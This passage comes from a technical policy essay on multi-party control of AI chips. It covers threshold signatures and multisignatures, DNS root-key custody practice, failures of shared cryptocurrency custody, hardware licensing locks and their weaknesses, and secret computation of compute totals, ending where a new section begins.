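FROST is a protocol for producing a threshold signature from such shares. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, set out its specification. A coordinator passes messages between the signatories but needs no share of its own. A simplified version, in which A and B approve an order, goes like this:

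1. A picks a random secret number, 7, and B picks 3. Each publishes its number in disguise, as 72 and 100.
2. The coordinator sends both of them the order and the two published numbers. The product of 72 and 100 leaves 93 after division by 103, and this is the first half of the signature.
3. Each signatory computes a short fingerprint of the 93, the public key and the order. Say it comes out as 4.
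4. A adds its random number to its weight times its share times the fingerprint. That is 7 + 2 × 8 × 4 = 71, which leaves 3 after division by 17. B does the same and gets 3 − 1 × 11 × 4 = −41, which leaves 10.
5. The coordinator adds 3 and 10. The signature is the pair 93 and 13.

A chip accepts the signature if 8¹³ and 93 × 14⁴ leave the same remainder after division by 103. Both leave 30. The check works because the two answers add up to

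(7 + 3) + 4 × (2 × 8 − 11),

and the last bracket equals the secret, 5. Nobody ever calculates that bracket by itself. The coordinator sees only the 3 and the 10, and the random numbers mask the shares inside them.

In the full protocol, each signatory picks two random numbers and combines them in a way that depends on the order and on everything the others published. This prevents a forgery attack that worked against earlier protocols. Signatories must never reuse a random number. If A answered two different orders with the same 7, anyone who saw both answers could subtract one from the other to cancel the 7, then solve for A's share.

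A signing session fails unless every signatory that joins it finishes. Under a 5-of-7 threshold, if one of the chosen five drops out or sends a malformed answer, the coordinator has to start again with a different five. The coordinator can tell who sent a malformed answer, but the protocol does not identify a signatory that stays silent. Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding misbehaving signatories from future sessions, and they count refusal to take part as misbehaviour. That may suit a payment system, but in a shutdown switch it would exclude a regulator that voted no by refusing to sign, so the switch would need a separate way to send a signed refusal.

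The specification also leaves key generation to its users. The only method it describes, in an appendix, relies on a trusted dealer. A government that ordered "a FROST system" without specifying how the key should be generated could get one whose supplier had once held the whole key.

### One signature or several

A multisignature avoids most of this complexity. Each signatory makes an ordinary key pair and signs on its own, without having to be online at the same time as the others. The table compares the two approaches for a 5-of-7 switch. Ed25519 is a common signature scheme, and ML-DSA is a newer one that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

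| | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | Seven public keys and the rule | One public key |
| Size of an approval with Ed25519 | 320 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Size with the smallest version of ML-DSA | 12,100 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Can the chip see who signed? | Yes | No |
| To replace a signatory | Change the list on every chip | Issue new shares |

Size matters little for a data centre, which can easily handle even 12 kilobytes, but a very small circuit on the chip might have difficulty with that much data.

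Accountability is a stronger reason to prefer multisignatures. If a training run ends in disaster, five separate signatures show which five parties approved it, whereas a threshold signature looks the same whichever five made it. The coordinator can check each party's contribution and keep a log, but the public then has to trust that log.

A threshold signature also hides the threshold. FROST can produce signatures that any ordinary Ed25519 checker accepts, so a chip needs no special circuit to check them, but the chip also cannot tell whether a group or a single signer produced them. Five of the seven signatories could agree to issue new shares under a 2-of-7 rule, and the chips would accept signatures made with those shares. With a multisignature, the same five would have to change the rule on the chips, where an inspector could see it.

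Threshold signatures do better on the last row of the table, especially if the public key is part of the chip's circuitry, as in Petrie's design. A multisignature chip built that way could never replace its original seven signatories.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented case of shared key custody is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers so that a computer can tell whether someone has altered them. The signatures trace back to a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps copies of this key at two sites, on the east and west coasts of the United States.

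The copies are kept in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign internally so that the key never has to leave them unencrypted. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. A second group of seven outsiders holds Shamir shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them must cooperate to recover it. Using the key therefore takes fewer people than rebuilding it elsewhere, which seems sensible because only rebuilding could create a copy outside the two sites.

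Each site has its own seven officers, who cannot reach the module by themselves. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a signing ceremony: three officers, an administrator, two internal witnesses, a technician and two staff members who each know the combination of a different safe. One safe contains the module. The other contains the officers' smartcards in deposit boxes, and opening each box takes both the officer's key and the administrator's key.

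These precautions divide access to the key, but the whole key still exists inside each module, and no threshold signature is involved. The officers' cards also stay on IANA's premises, and the policy document publishes the PIN for all of them, 11223344. If an officer's key is unavailable, the procedure allows staff to force the box open in front of a witness. The outsiders' control therefore depends heavily on honest witnesses and tamper-evident bags. That is reasonable for a technical community whose members want the same thing. Two rival governments would probably each insist on keeping their share of a key at home, which a threshold signature would allow.

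The ceremonies usually take place four times a year, and each produces signatures for the following quarter. IANA allows for delays by holding the ceremony at least 33 days before that quarter begins. It divides the quarter into ten-day slots and makes each slot's signature valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap. A licensing scheme that must not miss renewals could use the same early signing and overlap.

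A dead-man's switch for AI chips should not copy IANA's emergency measure for DNS. When IANA has reason to fear that it cannot hold future key ceremonies, its policy allows it to sign further ahead and store the extra signatures. This is safe for DNS because everyone wants the system to keep running. With a dead-man's switch, anyone holding a store of future licences could keep the chips running after the signatories had refused to sign more. Petrie's chips would not accept stored licences, because each licence has to include a fresh nonce from the chip.

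But the nonces create a problem of scale. Petrie estimates his design's licence use by assuming a million chips with a thousand locking circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, which is too many for any regulator to read.

DNS handles a milder version of this problem with two levels of keys. In the ceremony, the root key signs a set of working keys, which Verisign uses for everyday signatures. The signatories of an AI switch could likewise meet to approve a policy and let their own machines jointly sign licences under it until it expired. If a policy lasted three months, signatories who changed their minds might have to wait up to three months for the chips to stop, unless they had also agreed on a way to withdraw it early.

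### Losing shares and replacing signatories

Backups make it less likely that the signatories will lose so many shares that nobody can license the chips again, but each extra copy gives a thief another place to look. Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places. A 5-of-7 group can also lose two shares and still sign, but it has to notice those losses before it loses a third. IANA makes its backup holders prove once a year that they still have their shares.

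When one of those holders steps down, the successor receives the same share in the same sealed bag, after staff check the seal. If a share is missing and IANA decides to issue a new set, all seven holders must attend. For the crypto officers, IANA changes the lock on the deposit box.

Threshold signatories can replace their shares without changing the secret. Starting from the shares 8, 11 and 14, they jointly generate a line that passes through zero, such as 4x, and each adds its point on that line to its share. The new shares are 12, 2 and 9, which lie on 5 + 7x, so the secret is still 5 and the public key is still 14. A thief who stole A's old share and B's new one would calculate 2 × 8 − 1 × 2 = 14, which is not the secret. If the group refreshes its shares every week, an attacker has to steal two shares in the same week.

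Resharing extends this to a new group. Suppose A and B want to hand over to seven new signatories. Each multiplies its share by its weight, which gives 16 for A and −11, or 6 modulo 17, for B. These add up to 22, which is 5 modulo 17, the original key. A and B then each split their number among the newcomers using a degree-4 curve, which sets a 5-of-7 threshold, and every newcomer adds the two pieces it receives to get its new share. The key stays the same, so the chips need no update.

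The old shares still work, though. If B and C kept their shares, 11 and 14, they can recover the key, 5, even years after leaving, and the chips will accept the licences they issue. Refreshing the shares does not prevent this, because it only stops people from combining old shares with new ones. Every group that ever held the key could still issue licences, including current members who kept copies of their shares from an earlier round.

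People are likely to guard a share less carefully once it no longer matters to them. If that raised an attacker's chance of controlling each share from 5% to 20%, the chance of forging a 5-of-7 approval with an old set of shares would rise from about 0.0006% to about 0.5%.

No protocol can prove that a signatory has erased a share, so the most direct remedy is to ensure that signatories never see their shares. A hardware security module could generate the share and use it for signing and resharing without ever exporting it. A departing signatory would hand back the module, and the others would watch it being destroyed. This costs little, but everyone has to trust the modules' manufacturers, and the seven signatories should not all use the same model.

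Another remedy is to limit what each key can unlock. Petrie suggests different keys for different batches of chips. If the signatories generate a new key for each year's production, people who left in 2028 have no power over chips made in 2029. They keep their power over older chips, but those matter less as they wear out. The signatories must, however, guard a growing number of keys and issue separate licences for each.

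A chip could also store several public keys and permanently disable one when it receives a signed order. The signatories would have to create the spare keys before the factory made the chip and keep them safe for years. The larger weakness is that the order has to reach the chip. An owner cooperating with former signatories would block it, just as a hostile owner would block a stop command.

### Retiring a key

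DNS can replace its root key completely, because the computers that check signatures can learn a new one. It did so for the second time in October 2026, on a schedule listed by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators. The new key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, and computers that update automatically were due to trust it 30 days later. It began signing on 11 October 2026, 21 months after it appeared. The old key is due for revocation on 11 January 2027.

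ICANN (2026) warned in May that operators who failed to update might be unable to look up addresses after the change. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch went as planned, though ICANN had received reports that it affected some systems. The first replacement, in 2018, came a year late. IANA generated a replacement key in 2023 but never put it into service, because the security modules that held it were reaching the end of their support, according to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure. A supplier's business decision can therefore put a key out of use even if nobody has stolen it.

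IANA keeps a root key for 30 days after it goes out of use, then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site. If someone steals or loses the key before then, IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* provides for an unscheduled replacement. A chip with a fixed public key can't be given a new one, so if an attacker obtained the matching private key, the owners could only replace the chip or trust that nobody would use the key against them.

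Quantum computers might eventually make such a theft unnecessary. A large enough one could work out a private key from an Ed25519 public key, because the disguise in the example above would no longer hide the number. The US standards agency, NIST, plans to stop allowing signature schemes with this weakness by 2035, when a chip designed today could still be running.

NIST already has quantum-resistant replacements for ordinary signatures, including ML-DSA, but splitting the signing among several parties is harder with them. In FROST, the final signature is the sum of the parties' contributions. An ML-DSA signer has to discard any attempt that would reveal something about the key and try again, often several times. A group has to decide together whether to discard each attempt, without revealing the failed ones. Hash-based signatures, which are also quantum-resistant, offer no convenient way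 to add contributions together.

Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invited cryptographers to propose threshold schemes. Submissions for NIST's own signature schemes must produce signatures that an ordinary checker accepts. Teams must also discuss how to recover when an attacker compromises signatories one after another, the problem that refreshing addresses. NIST reports that teams had presented 60 preliminary proposals by October 2026. Three of them, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, are threshold versions of ML-DSA, and the Mithril and TALUS teams disclosed patents or patent applications that might apply. The list also includes FROST, as well as proposals for hash-based signatures and for FALCON, a scheme that NIST plans to standardise.

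These are plans for submissions. The full versions need a security analysis and open-source code, and NIST has yet to confirm the deadline for them. It wants them as reference material for possible later recommendations. For anyone choosing a quantum-resistant switch now, a multisignature of ordinary ML-DSA signatures would be better. It is bulky and its membership is harder to change, but it needs no new cryptography.

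### How shared custody has failed

Cryptocurrency companies use multisignatures and threshold signatures to protect large sums, and thieves have tested these schemes harder than anyone has tested the root key. Three of the biggest losses came from failures in the arrangements around the cryptography, which itself was not broken.

Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, lost about $620 million in March 2022. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine keys, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four. Sky Mavis had also received permission to sign for the holder of a fifth key during a busy period the previous autumn. Nobody withdrew that permission when the period ended, so the company could still approve withdrawals alone. Sky Mavis did not notice the loss for six days, and afterwards it raised the threshold to eight signatures.

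Multichain, a service for moving funds between blockchains, used MPC to divide its keys among several computers. In July 2023, about $125 million left its accounts without authorisation. The company then disclosed that Chinese police had detained its chief executive in May, and that all the computers holding the key shares ran under his personal cloud account, which his colleagues could not access. Splitting a key is meant to prevent such dependence on one person, but his arrest left the other staff unable to run the service or protect the funds.

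Both companies had counted keys when they should have counted the people who controlled them. A switch for AI chips could fail in the same way if a regulator short of engineers let the developer host the regulator's signing machine, or if all seven signatories rented space from one cloud provider. An annual inventory like IANA's would not catch this, because every share would be in its assigned place. Auditors would have to ask who can log in to each machine and who can sign on whose behalf.

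The largest loss, about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, had a different cause. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The wallet required several people to sign, and they did so because their screens showed a routine transfer, when the data they were signing gave away control of the wallet. More signatories would not have helped much if they had all relied on the same display.

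A signed order to an AI chip is a string of numbers that no official can read, so the signatories would face the same danger. Someone who believed they were renewing a hospital's licence might be approving a training run. FROST does not protect against this, because it signs whatever the coordinator sends, and Connolly and colleagues leave it to each application to check the content. In the root ceremony, by contrast, the officers' module signs a request only after a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out its fingerprint, or the software traces it to the previous request. For an AI switch, each signatory could use software from its own supplier to turn the order back into plain language, and sign only if the chips, purpose and expiry date were the ones it had agreed to.

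## Making chips obey the joint decision

A shared switch needs chips that obey the signatories even when the owner objects, and engineers have proposed three kinds of lock. A firmware lock uses the control software and security features that some chips already have. An embedded off-switch spreads thousands of tiny locks through the chip. A FlexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a supervising processor beside the chip and seals both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All three can check signatures from several parties, but each adds someone those parties have to trust.

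### One licence from request to expiry

Petrie's design for the embedded off-switch is the most detailed. The chip contains thousands of "security blocks", each doing a small job that the chip cannot do without. One example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1.

Suppose a chip with 1,000 blocks has just powered on. Every block's usage allowance is zero, so the chip cannot compute anything. Licensing it takes six steps:

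1. Each block generates a nonce of 128 random bits, using a small circuit whose timing varies unpredictably.
2. A controller on the chip collects the nonces, about 16 kilobytes in all, and the owner passes them to the signatories.
3. The signatories sign each nonce, and the owner brings the signatures back.
4. Each block checks that its signature is valid under the public key built into its wiring, and that it matches the nonce the block has just generated.
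5. If so, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. A switch that handles 1.7 billion packets a second would need about 73 trillion operations for half a day.
6. The block subtracts one for every operation. At zero it stops routing packets, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The owner handles every message but cannot turn any of them into a second licence. The chip holds no secret to steal, and an old signature only fits an old nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one already licensed at about 1 in 10²⁵. (His footnote assumes 36 trillion earlier licences over five years, but the factors it lists multiply to 3.65 trillion. The slip makes reuse look more likely than it is.)

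The licence expires after a certain amount of work, not on a certain date, so the signatories can limit how much more computing the chip does but not when it does it. If they refuse to renew the licence, an owner who leaves the chip powered but idle can still use the remaining allowance months later.

Each block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks this gate count leaves little room for resisting physical attacks, which takes a good deal of extra circuitry in smartcards and payment terminals. That may be right, but even if the extra protection made every block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would use only about 2% of the chip.

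An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness. The design uses many blocks so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. But this also means that a single failed block can make the chip produce errors. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips would lose a block that year.

Petrie mentions joint approval only as a protection against stolen keys and as a subject for future work. A block could check several signatures in turn with the same circuit, so a multisignature would add little to the block's size. A threshold signature would be harder to support because the block checks ECDSA signatures and FROST produces a different kind. The designers would have to change the circuit or use a more complicated signing protocol.

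### Who can replace the lock

A firmware lock would be quicker to introduce. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small signed file that lists the chip it is for, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts a licence only if the signature is valid, the file names that chip, and its licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. The chip then records the number, so that the owner cannot use the file twice, and runs until it has used up the allowed cycles.

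A chip needs three security features to enforce the joint decision. Secure boot stops the chip from running firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the lock. Secure memory keeps the record of used licences where the owner cannot change it. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's product description that the H100 has all three, and estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six.

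The secure memory may be small, however. It can consist of microscopic fuses that each change only once, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse and a chip had 100 for a five-year life, licences would have to last 18 days on average. Signatories who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long. Switching the chip off also ends the current licence early, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses faster.

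The manufacturer is the bigger problem for shared control. Petrie suggests that licences could need signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. But the regulators' public key is part of the firmware, and the chip runs any sufficiently recent firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer, or a thief who had its signing key, could therefore release a version that skips the licence check.

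A FlexHEG avoids this by applying the threshold to the firmware as well. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the procedure in a few lines of code. The supervising processor, called the guarantee processor, computes a fingerprint of the proposed update and checks the signatures that came with it. It ignores signatures from unlisted parties and repeat signatures from the same party, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid ones. Without the rule about repeats, one signatory could approve an update alone by signing it k times.

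An owner might decline to install an update that tightened the rules. To prevent this, each operating licence would state the oldest firmware version the chip may run, and a chip running anything older would stop. If licences lasted three months, an owner could delay a new rule by up to three months.

In the most secure version of the design, the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, so it can check what the chip is about to compute. This lets the signatories approve one particular training run. The firmware lock and the embedded off-switch cannot do this, because their licences permit any computation until the allowance runs out. *Technical Options* suggests building the guarantee processor into the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre, since another company can replace that card without redesigning the chip.

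The signatories would then have to trust whoever made the guarantee processor. *Technical Options* proposes publishing the processor's design for anyone to examine. It also suggests fitting three processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by majority vote. The hardware would have its own 2-of-3 threshold, so one dishonest manufacturer could not decide the result.

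| | Firmware lock | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory | Thousands of extra circuits in a new chip | A guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure |
| Whom the signatories must trust | The manufacturer, which can replace the lock | The chip's designer and factory | The makers of the processor and the enclosure |
| Can it tell one job from another? | No | No | Yes, if the checking software works |
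| Can the signatories change its rules later? | Only through the manufacturer | No | Yes, by a k-of-n vote |

Ansari prefers an enclosed processor for international agreements because engineers can concentrate protection on one boundary, whereas an embedded off-switch has small circuits exposed all over the chip. But the enclosure is a single point of failure, and nobody has published measurements of how much inspecting all the traffic would slow the chip. For a switch that several governments share, the stronger argument for a FlexHEG is that no manufacturer can rewrite the rules alone.

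### One chip at a time, or all of them

Each nonce comes from one block on one chip, so the signatories can decide whose chips to license. Petrie and colleagues point out that a rule covering every device gives the rule's makers little power over any one user, while a licensing authority can single out an owner.

The lock is sometimes meant to stop only some chips. If inspectors found that chips had disappeared from a data centre, a regulator could stop licensing those chips and leave the rest running. But signatories could use the same power to renew an ally's licences and let a competitor's lapse.

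The switch Buterin proposed in *d/acc* removes this choice, because one set of weekly signatures works on every device. It also removes the nonce, so the chip needs another way to distinguish this week's signatures from last week's.

The simplest way to stop an owner from using the same signatures twice is to number them. If the signatories sign "week 812", a chip that remembers the last number it used can accept only a higher one. Owners can still save signatures up, because the signatures are the same for everybody and anyone can keep every week's set. An owner who left a chip switched off for 52 weeks could then feed it those 52 sets one at a time, and it would run for a year after the signatories had stopped signing. *Technical Options* notes that owners could save up usage in this way if chips count cycles instead of time, and suggests requiring owners to report how much they use their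 chips.

A trusted clock would solve the problem, since the chip could reject any signature more than a week old. The clock would have to keep running when the owner cut the power, and the owner must not be able to set it back. A FlexHEG's sealed enclosure could have room for such a clock. Fitting a protected clock and a battery into each of 10,000 tiny blocks would be much harder.

Buterin also suggests that chips could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. This would stop the three bodies from secretly signing for a friend. The proof would not show that the signatures were recent, because old entries stay on the ledger and a chip's owner can keep newer ones from reaching the chip.

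The shared signature does have a practical advantage in secure data centres, because it only has to enter the building. It could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Nonces have to leave the building, and Petrie acknowledges that operators who keep their chips off the internet may worry about what else could leave with them.

| | Fresh nonces | Numbered licences for each chip | Shared weekly signatures |
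|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip needs | A random number generator | An identity number and secure memory | A trusted clock |
| Can signatories favour one owner? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can an owner save licences for later? | Hardly | Yes, without further checks | No, if the clock works |
| Must the chip send data out each time? | Yes | No | No |

It might be possible to keep the nonces but hide whose they are. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for checking a chip's location, where the chip would contact a trusted server anonymously so that the server could not choose which chips to ignore. If an independent service mixed the nonces from all owners before the signatories saw them, the signatories could only approve or refuse the whole batch. However, the batch would include nonces from any stolen chips, so approving it would license those chips too.

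The choice therefore depends on what the lock is for. Enforcing export controls means telling a stolen chip from a lawful one, which requires licences for individual chips. An agreement to pause AI development worldwide must apply equally to rivals, so the shared signature seems better for that, if someone can build the clock.

### Two billion signatures a day

Fresh nonces are also why a million chips would need two billion licences a day, assuming 1,000 blocks on each chip. With 10,000 blocks, the number in Petrie's area estimate, the signatories would have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second. A 5-of-7 multisignature would require five times as many.

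Petrie does not discuss how the signatories would cope. They could sign the nonces in batches using a standard technique called a Merkle tree. With four nonces, A, B, C and D, a computer makes a short fingerprint of A and B together, another of C and D together, and a third of those two fingerprints. The signatories sign only the third fingerprint. To show the block that made A that the signature covers its nonce, the owner sends it B, the fingerprint of C and D, and the signature. The block recomputes the third fingerprint and checks the signature against it.

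Each extra layer doubles the number of nonces, so 30 layers are enough for a billion. The signatories could then license all the chips with two signatures a day, and each block would receive just under a kilobyte of fingerprints as proof. The block would need an extra circuit to compute fingerprints, which might double its size.

Whoever assembled the tree could leave out a competitor's nonces or add those of stolen chips, and the signatories could not detect this from the fingerprint alone. Each signatory should therefore get the full list and rebuild the tree before signing. A billion nonces take up 16 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can handle. Owners should also be able to submit their nonces to any signatory, so that no single signatory could deliberately leave them out.

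Batches twice a day would still be too slow for chips that restart unexpectedly. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day, while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, according to *Technical Options*. With an embedded off-switch, any interruption that cut a chip's power would reset its allowance to zero. The chip would then need a new licence immediately, even at night.

The signatories could delegate this routine work. In the firmware design, Petrie suggests that regulators sign the licences and chip manufacturers distribute them from their existing servers. This is fairly safe, because manufacturers cannot create valid licences themselves. This arrangement doesn't work with fresh nonces, because nobody can sign a nonce before the chip has generated it, so a delegate that answers requests when the signatories are unavailable needs its own signing key.

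If the chips accept that key without limit, the delegate can license or refuse any chip, so a single holder again controls them. An expiry date on the key would not help much, because the blocks have no clock to tell when it has passed.

One solution would be to give each block two counters. Once a month, the signatories would sign a nonce that set a ceiling on the block's total work. The delegate would release part of that amount each day, and the block would stop if either counter reached zero. A dishonest delegate could then keep a chip running only until it reached the ceiling. The ceiling would have to survive a loss of power, so the block would need some secure memory, which the main version of Petrie's design does not use.

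The delegate could still stop chips by refusing to release anything. To prevent this, the signatories could appoint several delegates and let an owner use whichever one responded. All the delegates would have to share the same ceiling.

| Who issues the daily licences | Can one party keep chips running alone? | Can one party stop them alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate with an unlimited key | Yes | Yes |
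| One delegate under a monthly ceiling | Only up to the ceiling | Yes |
| Any of several delegates under a monthly ceiling | Only up to the ceiling | No |
| The signatories' own machines, five of seven together | No | No |

The last arrangement is the best if the signatories have the resources for it. Each would continuously run a server that automatically signed under a policy they had all agreed on. The servers would need protection from attackers, as the earlier failures of shared custody showed, and every restarted chip would have to wait for five of them to respond. For a small regulator that cannot run such a server, several delegates under a ceiling would be a reasonable second choice.

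### Tampering, sabotage and mistakes

A chip's owner has years of unsupervised access to it, so designers have to decide how strong an attack the lock should withstand. Petrie aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Protecting every chip would be much harder and less useful, since a large training run needs thousands of chips.

Ansari divides attackers into three types. Companies that want to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded groups outside government could attempt physical attacks on selected chips. National laboratories could take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would cost more than it was worth, even for them. Ansari concludes that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, where a government that tampers with the equipment can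 expect inspectors to notice.

Tamper evidence suits an agreement whose members want to appear to comply, but it does little against a government that has openly left the agreement and no longer cares what inspectors find. *Technical Options* makes this distinction and says that a lock meant to control future use must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the lock. Tamper evidence alone is therefore too weak for a shutdown switch shared by rival governments.

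Enclosures that respond to tampering already exist for small cryptographic devices. When *Technical Options* appeared in April 2025, four products from two companies had the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to cool it. According to *Technical Options*, national governments could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is unknown.

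Anyone who could trigger a chip's self-destruct mechanism remotely could permanently shut down a data centre without any signatory's approval. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep this tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message could set it off. A faulty sensor could still destroy a chip by mistake.

Sabotaging chips during design or manufacture would be more efficient for a national government than attacking finished chips one by one, because a single hidden change could affect a whole production run. The governments subject to the lock might even help design it, and some might want a secret way to bypass it or to disable their rivals' chips.

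Inspectors can look for such changes by taking a random sample of chips apart and comparing them with the approved design. Say they examine 1 device in 1,000, and 1,000 devices somewhere in the total are compromised. Each compromised device has a 0.999 chance of escaping the sample, so the probability of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

The chance of finding at least one compromised chip does not depend on the total number of chips. Inspecting 1 chip in 1,000 gives a chance of about 10% if 100 chips are compromised, 63% if 1,000 are, and over 99.99% if 10,000 are, which is the number Petrie wants to guard against. Inspecting 3 in 1,000 would raise the 63% to 95%. Inspection destroys the chips, so for a million chips this would mean losing 3,000 instead of 1,000.

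These figures assume that the inspectors choose the sample themselves and recognise every compromised chip in it. If they recognised only half of them, the 63% would fall to 39%. When every chip contains the same hidden change, a larger sample doesn't help much, because inspectors who knew what to look for could find it in any chip. A small guarantee processor with a published design is easier to check for such changes than a whole AI chip, whose manufacturer keeps most of the design secret.

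Honest mistakes are also a danger. A single flawed firmware release can undo the lock on every chip that has not yet moved to a later version. The manufacturer can fix the flaw, but an owner who benefits from it has no reason to install the fix unless a licence requires it. If the flaw is in the wiring of an embedded off-switch, nobody can fix it.

Petrie proposes putting several different kinds of block in each chip, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. Some would use secret keys shared with the authoriser instead of public keys, in case quantum computers break the public-key scheme. Others would use no cryptography and instead require selected bits of a long secret stored in the block.

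These alternatives are awkward for shared control because anyone who holds a block's secret key can license that block. If the factory programmed the keys and kept a copy, it could license the blocks by itself. Each signatory would need to install its own secret, or the signatories would need to compute the answers jointly by MPC.

### Chips already sold and chips not yet designed

A firmware lock is probably the quickest way to reach chips already in use, but their owners would have to install it. Where the law cannot compel them to, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of easier export approval for future chips, or of keeping the warranty. Remote attestation could then confirm that a chip had the new firmware and could not revert to the old version. An owner who didn't plan to buy more chips from the manufacturer would have little reason to cooperate.

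Engineers could also add some FlexHEG parts, such as a new network card, to existing chips. *Technical Options* estimates that this might be possible within two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing data centres. If the lock were built into the chip itself, the signatories would have to wait for new chips to replace the old. Adding a lock to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that.

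Growth in the number of chips would help. *Technical Options* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued, and all new chips but no old ones had locks, chips without locks would supply 43% of the total after a year, 19% after two and 8% after three. A joint shutdown could therefore remove 90% of the computing power, the lower end of Buterin's target, about 2.8 years after the first locked chips went on sale. Removing 99% would take about 5.5 years, or longer if anyone kept making chips without locks.

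In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari rated joint approval of training runs "speculative", the category for ideas without a clear route to construction, and stated that no prototype existed. The FlexHEG work had produced a hardware prototype by April 2025 that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. These measurements could help show what kind of job a chip is running, but they do not lock the chip.

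Checking five signatures instead of one is easy once a chip can check any, so the lower rating for joint control may reflect the other open questions that Ansari lists. These are mostly about the signatories, such as who they should be and how they should manage their keys, but Ansari also asks how much delay their approval would add to the start of a training run. A manufacturer could build an off-switch for a single regulator without settling most of these questions. If it then wired that regulator's public key into the chips, adding other signatories later would mean replacing the chips or persuading the regulator to share its key.

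## Checking compute records without revealing them

The details signatories need to judge a training run are often commercial or state secrets. A developer's compute total gives clues about its budget and next model, and a register of a country's chips would help anyone planning to attack those chips. Governments have so far avoided this conflict between verification and secrecy by trusting developers' reports. Ansari found that EU, US and British policies all relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

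An inspector trusted by everyone could read the records and announce only the answer, but Petrie and colleagues think the major powers would find it extremely difficult to agree on an inspector. Multi-party computation can replace the inspector for some questions, such as whether total compute exceeds a cap, whether two registers list the same chip, or whether a proposal passed in a secret ballot.

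### Adding up compute in secret

Suppose three developers have agreed to keep their combined training compute below 900 units this year. They have used 320, 150 and 410 units. Each splits its figure into three random shares, as in the earlier count of training runs, but here the last three digits of the shares' sum give the figure, a method called additive sharing modulo 1,000.

| Developer | Compute used | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
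|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 | 517 | 268 | 535 |
| B | 150 | 604 | 91 | 455 |
| C | 410 | 233 | 872 | 305 |
| Sum (last three digits) | 880 | 354 | 231 | 295 |

If the developers announce their column sums, 354, 231 and 295, everyone can work out the total of 880.

The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. If C had used 710 units, the true total would be 1,180, but the calculation would keep only the last three digits, 180, and the group would seem to be far below the cap. A real project ran into a similar limit in March 2018, when nine companies in Boston pooled figures on their spending with minority-owned businesses and one company's figure exceeded the system's maximum of about 4.3 billion. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* how they moved all the shares to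 a larger modulus without opening them, learning only that this company's figure exceeded the old limit.

The signatories only want to know whether the total is below the cap of 900, so they don't need to see that it is 880. To hide the total as well, the developers have to keep their column sums secret and jointly compare the total with the cap.

### Multiplying and comparing

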